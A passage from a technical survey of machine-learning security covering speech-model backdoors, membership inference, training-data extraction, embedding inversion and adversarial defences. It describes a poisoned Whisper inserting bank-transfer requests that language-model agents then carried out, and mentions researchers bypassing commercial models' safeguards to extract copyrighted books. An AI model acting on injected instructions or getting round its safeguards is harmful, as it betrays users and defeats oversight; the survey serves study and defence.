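The poisoned Whisper-medium added a request for a bank transfer to 93.2% of the target's new recordings and 1.7% of other people's. Krčo and colleagues gave the altered transcripts to language-model agents as the user's own words, so the agents had no evidence that the speaker hadn't asked for the money. In a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer for 47.9% (Claude Haiku) to 82.3% (Claude Opus) of the transcripts containing the request. Multiplying the two rates implies that roughly 45% to 77% of the target's recordings would lead to a transfer.

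A subtler backdoor that added or removed "not" worked on only 35.0% of suitable recordings. It also raised the word error rate on one clean test set from 6.7% to 19.7%, which a careful developer would notice. The choice of voice matters too. A backdoor that replaced the transcript with a fixed phrase worked 90.2% of the time for the main target but only 50% to 68% of the time for four other people. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies reduced the main target's rate to 53.2%, but results varied greatly between training runs, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on phone calls.

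Fine-tuning on clean speech almost eliminated the fixed-phrase backdoor from Whisper-medium, and the attack's success rate fell to at most 2.3% for the two speakers tested. Fine-tuning was less reliable on Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a model that takes audio directly. After training on one clean dataset, the success rate fell from 41.8% to 19.2% for one speaker, but only from 50.9% to 45.7% for the other.

Whisper doesn't always recover so easily. When Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Whisper-small on clean speech, their word-swapping attack still succeeded 86.0% of the time, down from 90.8%. This may be because every clean recording contains a voice, so ordinary training teaches the recogniser to transcribe all voices alike, but no clean recording contains the attacker's noise. The two studies also used different data and training settings, and neither tested the other's trigger.

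## What can an attacker learn about the text and recordings a model was trained on?

A privacy attack may reveal no more than whether one record was in the training data, or it may recover most of a novel.

### Testing for a single record

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so that loss is usually lower than on new examples. The simplest form of membership inference sets a threshold τ and guesses that record *x* was in the training data if

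ℓ(*x*) < τ

This ignores how hard each record is. A stock phrase has a low loss in almost any language model, while a doctor's note full of rare terms may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore judged each record by its own standard. Their attack, LiRA, trains many *reference models* on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the record and half don't. It then checks which group the target model's loss fits better:

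Λ = *p*(loss | trained with *x*) / *p*(loss | trained without *x*)

Suppose the loss on the doctor's note averages 2.0 in the reference models that trained on it and 3.0 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.1, the ratio is about 5, which points to membership. A general threshold of 1.5 would have missed the note. (LiRA actually uses a rescaled version of the model's confidence, because raw losses don't follow a bell curve.)

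Average accuracy, the usual score for such attacks, can hide how dangerous they are. Suppose a hospital trained a model on 1,000 of its 100,000 patient records. One attack catches 60% of the members but also flags 40% of the other records. That makes 600 correct guesses and 39,600 wrong ones, so a flagged record is a member only 1.5% of the time. Another attack catches 5% of the members and flags 0.1% of the other records. It makes 50 correct guesses and 99 wrong ones, so it is right about a third of the time. The second attack misses nearly all the members, but it poses a much greater privacy risk to the patients it flags.

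Carlini and colleagues found this problem in the loss threshold itself. On an image classifier, the threshold was right about 60% of the time when half the images were members. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. It was always right about the 1% with the highest loss, so it was good at identifying images that the model had *not* trained on.

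They also tested text by training a small version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, for 20 passes over half a million sentences from Wikipedia. With 256 reference models, LiRA identified 1.4% of the members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss threshold identified 0.1%, no better than guessing. In the hospital example, LiRA's rates would give 14 correct guesses and 99 wrong ones. An attacker who can also poison the training data may be able to make other people's records easier to detect.

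### Does this work on large language models?

Several attacks on large language models had reported AUCs of about 0.8. The AUC is the chance that a random member (a text the model was trained on) gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tests behind these scores were flawed because they used the model's training cutoff to separate members from non-members, which made the non-members newer. Newer texts mention different events and use different words, so an attack can score well by recognising those differences without detecting any trace of training. In controlled tests, the attacks often barely beat guessing.

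The poor results could mean that language models retain too little about individual texts, or that the attacks were too weak, since most of them used no reference models to save money. To find out, Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2 on ordinary web text and ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. They drew members and non-members at random from the same collection.

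| Parameters | Training | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 85 million | One pass | 0.699 |
| 302 million | One pass | 0.689 |
| 489 million | One pass | 0.547 |
| 1,018 million | One pass | 0.553 |
| 44 million | One pass over all the data | 0.620 |
| 44 million | Two passes over half the data | 0.744 |
| 140 million | Ten passes | 0.797 |

The attack can work, but its score stays below 0.7 under typical conditions, where a model is trained on each text once and larger models get more data. Repetition raises the risk, so fine-tuning is a greater worry than the original training, because developers often fine-tune on small, private datasets and go over them several times.

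Few attackers could afford to train 128 copies of a large model, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what real attacks would achieve, at least for models of this size. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes two cheaper attacks. One compares a text's likelihood with the average for about 100 slightly altered versions of it, and the other compares it with the likelihood under a reference model trained on text generated by the target model.

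LiRA's results for individual texts were also unstable. For many texts in the training data, the probability that LiRA correctly identified them as training data was close to 50%, and the standard deviation of this probability across training runs averaged 14 percentage points. Proving that a company trained on a particular document would require stronger evidence than one LiRA result.

### Getting the text itself

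An *extraction attack* makes the model reproduce its training text. Developers can measure the risk by planting a secret. In *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added random strings, called canaries, to the training data, then ranked every possible string of the same form by how probable the trained model found it:

exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

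If the secret is a nine-digit number, there are a billion possibilities. A model that has learned nothing about the secret will typically rank it near the middle, which gives an exposure of about 1. If the model ranks it first, the exposure is about 30, and an attacker who starts with the most probable number will find it on the first guess. Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed.

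An attacker looking for real secrets usually has no such list of candidates. In 2020, Carlini and others had GPT-2 generate a lot of text, then used membership scores to pick out passages it had probably memorised. One score compared the model's loss on a passage with the passage's size after ordinary file compression, because repetitive text has a low loss even if it wasn't in the training data. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), this work recovered hundreds of verbatim sequences, including rare and sensitive ones. Later work found that larger models memorise more, and that text repeated in the training data is easier to extract.

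Most of these studies measured averages over random passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, instead mapped individual books. They took a 100-token passage starting every ten characters, gave the model the first 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

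*p* = ∏ *p*(token *i* | all the tokens before it)

This number is tiny unless the model is nearly certain of every token. Even at 90% per token, 50 tokens come to only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries. They tested 14 models on 200 books, and most models memorised little of most books. The table shows how much of two novels lay within passages that three of the models would reproduce with at least the given probability:

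| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised practically all of Orwell's *1984*, and when given just the first few words of the first *Harry Potter* chapter, it reproduced nearly the whole book. Yet it had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from the collection both books came from. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular author's work a model has memorised.

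Cooper and colleagues checked that the method wasn't counting lucky guesses. They tested it on Phi 4, a model whose developers hadn't trained it on whole copyrighted books, and on the Llama models with books published after those models were trained. In these tests, the method found only widely copied text, such as famous quotations and copyright notices.

Those models were open, which let researchers calculate probabilities directly. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models. They supplied a short opening from a book and had the model continue it piece by piece. For two of the models, they first had to bypass the safeguards. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5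 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures aren't a ranking, because the settings differed between models. Most experiments with other copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four.

An attacker who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't prompt it with the opening of a training text. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports an attack that works without one. It drives the model into a state where its next-token predictions are very uncertain and it is more likely to output memorised text. The attack reached verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2% on Llama 2 70B.

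### How long must a match be?

A model can write the same few words as a book by chance, so a claim of extraction requires matching text of some minimum length. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, puts the accepted minimum at 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The note criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that commercial models fine-tuned on some novels could reproduce up to 85–90% of others.

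The 85–90% figure counts matches of only five words. The researchers gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt, generated 100 versions, and marked every five-word run that appeared anywhere in the book. A phrase such as "two cups on the table" would count whether the model had memorised it, picked it up from the summary or just written ordinary English. The paper has no control tests on books the models couldn't have seen, so nobody can tell how much of the figure is coincidence.

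Cooper co-wrote both of the book studies above and so has a stake in how the field measures memorisation, but the objection can be checked against the paper's own definition. The objection also doesn't apply to all of the paper's results. Cooper accepts the matches that ran to hundreds of words as real extraction, and earlier work had already shown that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text.

A private letter probably isn't quoted all over the web as novels like *Harry Potter* are, and the evidence on text that a model was trained on only once is more reassuring. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA had flagged most strongly as training data for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which really were. Extracting even the easiest of these with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts. An attacker can therefore detect that a text was in the training data even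 when the model is very unlikely to repeat it, though a model hundreds of times larger might memorize more.

### Turning stored vectors back into text

Text can leak through its embeddings even if no model was trained on it. Companies that make their documents searchable by meaning often store an embedding of each passage in a *vector database*. The numbers in an embedding mean nothing to a person, so a company may guard them less carefully than the documents.

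An *embedding inversion* attack turns the numbers back into words. An early version, GEIA, trained a language model to write the text from the embedding in one go. Vec2Text, from 2023, corrects itself, as *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) and *ctELM* (2026) describe:

1. A network trained for the purpose guesses the text from the stolen embedding *e*.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the same embedding model, which gives *ê*.
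3. A second network takes the guess, both embeddings and the difference *e* − *ê*, and writes a better guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps until the embeddings are close enough.

The difference between the embeddings shows the second network how the guess is wrong, so each round starts from better information than the last.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted Vec2Text to two commercial embedding models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about one sentence. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Vec2Text recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces. These texts weren't patient records, and longer passages are probably harder to recover. But a guess with one small word wrong counted as a failure, even though it may still reveal a diagnosis.

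Vec2Text needs many queries to the embedding model, or a copy of it, to train its networks. Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, in which the attacker trains a text generator on their own embedding model and then learns a matrix *W* that translates the victim's embeddings into the attacker's:

*e*(attacker) ≈ *W* · *e*(victim)

Recovering text from its embedding takes only a small number of leaked embeddings and the ability to query the victim's embedding model. Zero2Text, from 2026, needs only the queries. A language model proposes sentences, and the attack uses them to improve its translation between the victim's embeddings and the attacker's own. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret would hinder these attacks, but many companies use one of a few popular services, so an attacker could often guess it.

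Adding random noise to the stored embeddings makes inversion harder, but it also blurs the differences between documents, so too much noise makes the search return the wrong ones. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions another defence, which multiplies every embedding by a secret number. This looks weak on its own, because if the embedding model normally produces vectors of length 1, an attacker can rescale a stolen vector to that length without knowing the secret.

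### Gradients sent over a network

In *federated learning*, phones or hospitals keep their data and train a shared model together. Each participant calculates a gradient from its own data and sends only that to a central server. The gradient can still reveal the data. An attacker who sees the gradient *g* and knows the current weights can look for an input that would have produced it:

minimise over *x*: ‖∇ℓ(*x*) − *g*‖²

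An attacker may be able to recover part of a participant's text without any search. If the model uses its word embeddings only for input, a word that isn't in the text has no effect on the loss through its embedding, so the gradient for that embedding is zero. From the non-zero gradients, the attacker can see which words are in the text, but not their order.

*A Method to Reveal Speaker Identity in Distributed ASR Training* (Dang, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) shows how gradient matching can identify the speaker of a training recording. Sharing one gradient averaged over many people's data makes such attacks harder than sharing a separate gradient for each recording.

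### Why recordings expose the speaker as well

Text mainly exposes what it says, but a recording also exposes the speaker's voice, which stays much the same across recordings. An attacker can therefore use new recordings of a person to test whether a company trained on any speech from that person.

In *The Audio Auditor*, Miao, Xue and colleagues (2019) proposed this as a way for customers to check voice services. It needs only the transcripts from the service. The auditor first trains their own recogniser, then trains a classifier to distinguish people in the recogniser's training data from other people. The classifier uses five features: the transcript's similarity to the words spoken, its missing characters, its extra characters, the length of the recording and the person's speaking speed. The auditor then applies this classifier to the service's transcripts.

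The classifier was right 78.81% of the time, and 75.38% when it had only nine recordings per person. Accuracy fell to about 70% on other recogniser designs and datasets, but was above 80% in a trial on Apple's Siri. The reported precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about a quarter of the people who weren't in the training data. If a service had trained on recordings of 1,000 people out of 100,000, only about 3% of those flagged would be in the training data. The classifier is therefore little help in searching a large population, but it is more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect that a service trained on a particular person's recordings.

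Averages can also hide a minority of speakers who are easy to detect. In *Evaluating the vulnerability of end to end automation speech recognition models*, strong regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, reduced an attack's overall accuracy to 52%, but the attack's precision was still above 75% for 25.3% of speakers. Some of those results may be due to chance, especially if the test had few recordings of each speaker.

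An auditor with more access can use the recogniser's loss. Teixeira, Pizzi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Membership Inference in ASR Model Auditing with Perturbed Loss Features*, measured the loss on each recording, then again after adding random noise and adversarial noise at various levels. The way the loss changes shows how firmly the model holds on to its answer. As in the Audio Auditor, they learned what to look for from a practice model. The table shows accuracy, where guessing would give 50%:

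| Practice model | Recordings, transcript errors | Recordings, perturbed losses | Speakers, transcript errors | Speakers, perturbed losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 69.8% | 88.1% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
| Same design, other data | 70.1% | 86.6% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| Different design, other data | 61.3% | 69.8% | 64.3% | 61.8% |

Using the model's losses greatly improves detection of single recordings but barely improves detection of speakers, perhaps because training lowers the loss on particular recordings and not on voices. The attack is much weaker when the auditor doesn't know the target's design, catching 6.0% of the training recordings at a false-positive rate of 1%. The recognisers also made 60 passes over their data, so a model trained on each recording once would probably leak less.

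### What newer speech models remember

The mismatch that inflated results on language models also occurs in speech. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) attacked two open models that take audio and respond in text. On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, the attack had an AUC of 0.938 against one of them. But a simple classifier that used only the audio, not the model, separated the training recordings from the test recordings with an AUC of 0.998, so the attack could have been detecting differences in how the recordings were made. On two datasets where such a classifier did no better than chance, the attack also did no better than chance, with AUCs between 0.489 and 0.524.

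Teixeira and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by using the same speakers for members and non-members when they tested single recordings.

Dong and colleagues also tested what the models memorize. On recordings from the European Parliament, the attack had AUCs of 0.620 and 0.681. When they replaced each voice with a synthetic one speaking the same words, both fell to about 0.5. They conclude that the models memorize the combination of a voice and its words, rather than either alone. This is plausible but not yet shown, because using a synthetic voice also removes the microphone and room sound of the original. The sound-only classifier had an AUC of 0.667 on these recordings, so the mismatch was present there too. But its scores had little correlation with the attack's, which is some evidence for the researchers' explanation.

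Models that produce speech may leak more about their training data. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) reports highly effective attacks on three fine-tuned text-to-speech models, targeting both speakers and individual recordings.

### Making a recogniser fill in a name

*Noise masking* can recover a word the attacker doesn't know, whereas membership inference only confirms a guess. Suppose an attacker knows that a training recording says "Mister … has Lyme disease" but not whom it names. The attacker plays the recogniser that sentence with noise in place of the name. Because a recogniser uses the surrounding words to fill in unclear ones, it may write the name from the training recording.

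Amid, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, tried to extract names from a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech, whose audiobooks contain thousands of names after the word "mister". When they replaced the name in a training recording with silence, the recogniser wrote the correct name 11.8% of the time. It wrote some name from the training data 55.2% of the time.

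The 11.8% rate for correct names is the better measure of leakage, because the recogniser also wrote a name for 49.1% of test recordings it had not been trained on. That mainly shows it had learned to put a name after "mister". The name was correct in only 0.9% of them, or one recording out of 111. The gap between 11.8% and 0.9% suggests that most of the correct names were memorised from the training data. The attacker also usually needed the original voice. When a synthetic voice read the training sentences, the rate fell to 1.6% with silence and 2.7% with other noises.

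Some speech models first learn from recordings without transcripts. Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024), in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, showed that even these models can leak names. They fine-tuned such a model to transcribe speech, using data from which they had removed names that follow a title, and ran the same attack. It recovered the right name from about 1.5% of the recordings used in the first stage of training and from none of the test recordings, so the model had learned what the names sounded like from the recordings alone. An attacker who ignored doubtful answers could raise the 1.5% figure to about 8%.

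Speech recognisers can also leak text that nobody spoke, because many use a separate language model to choose between possible transcripts. Huang, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Unintended Memorization in Language-Model-Fused ASR*, designed a way to detect canaries (random text planted to test for memorisation) in that language model's training data by querying only the recogniser. *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) tests for memorised recordings by speeding them up. If the model correctly transcribes speech that is too fast to follow, it has probably memorised the recording.

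### Removing repeats and names

Repetition makes text easier to extract, so developers often delete repeated passages from training data, which is called *deduplication*. This helps with the repetition they can find, but *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that large models memorise some text even after heavy deduplication.

Removing repeated data also works badly for short secrets such as names. Jagielski and colleagues deleted recordings with frequently repeated phrases until 35% of the data was gone, but this removed only about 5% of the three-word phrases that contained names. The attack still recovered the right name in between 0.6% and 1.1% of recordings. Names are sensitive partly because they are rare, so a search for repeats tends to miss them.

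Deleting every recording with a name after a title worked better, reducing the rate to between 0% and 0.3%, although the word error rate rose from 4.0% to 4.4%. But a developer has to know in advance what is sensitive, because a filter for names won't catch addresses or illnesses.

Amid and colleagues tried a more general method, replacing one random word in each training recording with silence and deleting it from the transcript so that the recogniser learned to leave gaps empty. They also added background noise to some recordings. Together, these changes cut the share of names the attacker recovered correctly from 11.8% to 0.3% when the attacker used silence, but only from 7.9% to 5.9% with other noises. The recogniser's accuracy hardly changed. Adding background noise alone made the leak worse.

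A company may also have to remove a person's influence from a model it has already trained. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) proposes doing this without retraining from scratch, by scattering the internal representations that the recogniser groups together for that speaker.

### What differential privacy guarantees

All these methods target leaks that someone has thought of. *Differential privacy* limits every attack at once, including unknown ones. Take two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models,

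Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

In other words, adding or removing one record barely changes which model is likely to come out. The number ε sets how much difference the record can make, and δ is a very small allowance for failure. The definition directly limits membership inference:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ

If δ is negligible and the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they can identify at most 0.27% of members when ε = 1 and about 5.5% when ε = 4. When ε = 8, the formula gives almost 300%, so it sets no limit. The attack may still fail, but the guarantee no longer ensures that it will.

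The usual way to train such a model changes each step in two ways. It shortens each record's gradient to a maximum length *C*, so that no record can have too much influence, then adds random noise to the total:

average gradient = (Σ shortened gradients + noise of size σ*C*) / batch size

The noise reduces accuracy. With *C* = 1, σ = 1 and 1,000 records per step, the average gradient has a length of at most 1. The noise is only 0.001 in each direction, but a model with 100 million parameters has 100 million directions, so the total length of the noise is about 10, at least ten times that of the average gradient. With 100,000 records per step, the noise would have a length of about 0.1, but each step would take a hundred times as much computing. Amid and colleagues left differential privacy out of their comparison partly because it can substantially reduce accuracy and increase computing for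 large models.

Less demanding protections may be enough for some purposes. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025) argues that weaker privacy guarantees can still limit extraction, though its tests on Google's Gemma 2 models found some memorisation even with a lot of noise. *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better* (2024) reports that limiting the size of gradients during training reduced both memorisation and word error rates in speech recognisers. This makes the method attractive in practice, but without added noise it gives no formal privacy guarantee.

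For speech, the privacy guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one recording, the guarantee for a person who contributed 50 recordings uses 50ε in place of ε. A strict ε of 0.1 then becomes 5, and the most an attacker could correctly identify as training data at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rises from 0.11% of recordings to about 15% of such speakers. To protect speakers properly, a developer has to limit the combined influence of each person's recordings, which requires knowing who is speaking in each one.

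## Which defences against altered inputs hold when the attacker knows them?

A new defence usually works against existing attacks, because nobody designed those attacks to get past it. A better test is an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and tries to get around it. By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included such a test, but passing it proved to be weak evidence that the defence worked. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke all of them, mostly with well-known tools.

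### A detector that failed the test

Twelve of the thirteen defences were designed to protect image classifiers. The thirteenth, from *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018), detects altered speech. The recogniser transcribes the first part of a recording on its own, then the whole recording. With ordinary speech, the short transcript closely matches the start of the full one. With an adversarial example, cutting the recording tends to disrupt the attacker's planted sentence, so the two transcripts differ. The paper reported that this detector resisted adaptive attacks.

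Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the paper's own attack sometimes failed even with no limit on the noise. An attacker who can add unlimited noise can drown out the speech completely, so the fault had to be in the attack. They aimed for a recording *x′* that satisfies both checks, where *t* is the attacker's sentence:

minimise loss(*f*(*x′*); *t*) + loss(*f*(first part of *x′*); first part of *t*)

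One version of the detector cuts the recording at a random point, so the attackers optimised the noise for cuts at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. The recogniser produced the attackers' chosen sentence every time, and the detector never raised an alarm. Evading the detector raised the median peak of the noise from 41 to 46 on a scale with 65,536 steps, an increase of about 1 dB.

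### Training on attacked text and cleaning the input

*Adversarial training* adds attacked examples to the training data with their correct labels. Ideally, the developer would train on the worst allowed alteration of every text:

minimise over θ: average of max over *x′* in *S*(*x*) of ℓ(*f*(*x′*; θ), *y*)

Here θ is the model's weights, *y* the correct label and *S*(*x*) the set of allowed alterations. Finding the worst case takes too long, so the developer uses an attack to approximate it. If that attack is weak, the model learns to resist only weak attacks. A method called ASCC trains on the whole region between a word's embedding and those of its synonyms. The attack can follow the gradient within this region, so it doesn't have to search through words.

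*Input cleaning* tries to undo the alteration without changing the model. A spelling corrector can turn "terrbile" back into "terrible", but an attacker who knows about the corrector can look for typos that it will repair wrongly. HotFlip's "loral", for instance, is one letter away from "local", "moral", "coral" and "floral". Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, consider letter-level attacks easy to detect with spelling correction, which is too optimistic against such an attacker.

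Unicode normalisation converts different encodings of the same character to one standard form. It doesn't merge the Latin and Cyrillic "a", so a developer also needs a table of look-alikes and rules for invisible characters. Because the set of characters is finite and public, a service that handles only English could block attacks that use such characters almost completely. Blocking them would be harder for a multilingual service.

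*Synonym encoding* gives all the words in a group of synonyms the same code. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping them doesn't change the classifier's input. The attacker can still use a synonym from outside the group, and large groups erase differences in meaning that the classifier needs.

### Checking 3.5 billion sentences at once

A failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. If each word in a ten-word text has eight synonyms, there are nine choices per position, including the original word, and 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions of the text. A classifier that processes 1,000 texts per second would take about 40 days to check them all. *Certification* replaces this check with a proof that no version in the set changes the classifier's answer.

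*Interval bound propagation* does this by tracking ranges of numbers instead of single values. For example, a word might have a two-number embedding (*a*, *b*), where *a* runs from 0.2 to 0.5 and *b* from −0.1 to 0.3 across the word and its synonyms. If the next layer computes 2*a* − 3*b*, the result lies between 2(0.2) − 3(0.3) = −0.5 and 2(0.5) − 3(−0.1) = 1.3. The program passes such ranges through every layer. If the correct class's lowest possible score is still above every other class's highest, none of the 3.5 billion versions can change the answer.

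The ranges are wider than they need to be, because they include combinations of numbers that match no word, and they widen at each layer. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) showed that training the network to lower the worst possible loss makes the ranges much narrower. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the method to changed letters as well as synonyms. The method works best on small networks, and according to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the ranges become useless on a network as deep as BERT. That paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews.

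Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, compared several defences on an LSTM that reads text in both directions. They used three word-swapping attacks, which search for weaknesses in the defended model but were not written with any of these defences in mind. The table gives each defence's accuracy on clean text and its lowest accuracy under the three attacks:

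| Defence | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | Yahoo topics, clean | Yahoo topics, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.2% | 74.7% | 6.5% |
| Synonym encoding | 86.8% | 61.9% | 72.3% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training (ASCC) | 84.3% | 74.2% | 70.7% | 61.7% |
| Interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 54.3% | 47.0% |
| Growth bounds | 89.6% | 76.8% | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Interval bounds lowered clean accuracy on Yahoo by 20 percentage points, and each round of training with them on IMDB took nearly five minutes, compared with 25 seconds for growth bounds. But unlike adversarial training and synonym encoding, interval bounds can provide a proof of robustness.

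Bouri and Saoud's own method, growth bounds, penalises the largest rate at which each output can change with each input during training, so that a small shift in an embedding has little effect. The paper reports 84.3% "certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, but this is the accuracy under one of the three attacks, and another attack reduced accuracy to 76.8%. The paper doesn't report the share of texts for which the bound proves robustness.

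A June 2026 follow-up, *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026), has the same problem. It also penalises how quickly those rates change, and reports attacked accuracy of at least 85.6% on IMDB and 87.5% on Yahoo for the same kind of LSTM, but only on texts that the model had already classified correctly. The model's clean accuracy on Yahoo was 66.4%, so it would get about 58% of all texts right under attack. The 2025 paper describes its test texts as a random sample. If its 67.0% counts all of them, the newer method does worse on Yahoo. The new term also cannot make the proof stronger, because the old bound already limits the total change in the output and the new bound is the old one plus a positive amount.

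### Voting over altered copies

Another kind of certificate treats the model as a black box. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each with random synonyms, and takes the classifier's most common answer. Changing a few words of the original changes the mix of copies only slightly, so a large enough majority can't be overturned. This works on BERT, but the causal-intervention paper found that SAFER's robustness came with a drop in clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

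Random masking hides words instead. Suppose a text has *n* words and each copy keeps only *s* of them. If an attacker changes *d* words, the share of copies that can be affected is at most

Δ = 1 − C(*n* − *d*, *s*) / C(*n*, *s*)

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. The fraction is the chance that a copy hides every changed word. With 20 words and four kept, Δ is 20% for one changed word, 37% for two and 51% for three. If there are two classes and 90% of the copies vote "positive", at least 53% still will after any two changes. Three changes could overturn even a unanimous vote. In practice, the program estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

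Hiding 16 words out of 20 also makes a text hard to classify. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) therefore fills the gaps with synonyms and discards copies whose meaning has drifted. In tests on GPT-3.5 with 1,000 copies per text, this defence covered an average of 1.58 word changes for one-sentence film reviews (1.24 with plain masking), 3.51 for news items (2.78) and 1.16 for maths problems (0.80). A smaller open model using the defence classified 91.0% of unaltered film reviews correctly, but the TextBugger attack still succeeded 41.3% of the time on film reviews.

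CluCERT's proof seems to have a gap. It assumes that a filled-in copy depends only on the words left visible, but the method replaces each hidden word with one of its synonyms, so an attacker who changes that word also changes what can replace it. A language model also selects the most important words beforehand. The certificate covers changes only to those words, but an altered text might lead to a different selection.

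Every certificate has a limited scope. Interval bounds and SAFER cover only the synonyms on the developer's list, and an attacker can use other words. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, BERT protected by SAFER classified 9.5% of IMDB reviews correctly under TextFooler, no better than the 10.3% for unprotected BERT, probably because TextFooler used words that weren't on the list.

Plain masking covers any replacement word, including "bad" for "good". A sentiment classifier that never changed its answer after such a swap would be overstable, so a larger certified number isn't always an improvement. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words at random and can also cover a limited number of insertions and deletions. *Text-CRS* (2023) adds random changes to word order. None of these methods covers free rewriting, which can change nearly every word and has no list of allowed results for a proof to check.

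### Cleaning up a recording

Compression and filtering are meant to remove the attacker's noise while leaving the speech intact. *WaveGuard* (2021) reports that such transformations often recover the correct transcript from existing attacks, but an attacker who knows the transformation can include it when optimising the noise. If the transformation has no usable gradient, the attacker can calculate one as though the transformation left the sound unchanged. If it is random, they can average the gradient over many runs.

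A vocoder goes further by rebuilding the whole waveform. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) reduced each recording to its energy in different frequency bands and used a vocoder to generate new sound from that. They tested this defence against Qin and colleagues' masked attack, which had made a Transformer recogniser write the attacker's sentence with only 4% of words wrong. After resynthesis, the recogniser no longer wrote that sentence, but it still got 37.4% of the spoken words wrong, or 15.8% if its training had included noisy speech. On clean recordings, resynthesis raised the word error rate only from 4.4% to about 5%.

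That attacker didn't know about the vocoder. When Żelasko and colleagues let the attacker follow the gradient through the vocoder as well, in a test on DeepSpeech 2, the word error rate rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, but the system still didn't output the attacker's sentence. This is encouraging for defence against hidden commands, but the attack ran for only 125 steps, and Tramèr and colleagues often found that tests of defences used too few steps.

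Smoothing adds random noise on purpose, to swamp the attacker's noise, and then has the recogniser transcribe several noisy copies. A vote between whole transcripts doesn't work, because 100 noisy copies typically give 100 different transcripts. In their 2021 paper on smoothing, Olivier and Raj solved this with ROVER, a method for combining the output of several recognisers. It lines up the transcripts word by word, allowing for missing and extra words, and takes the most common word at each position. Suppose three copies give these transcripts:

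- "please call a doctor today"
- "police call the doctor today"
- "please fall the doctor today"

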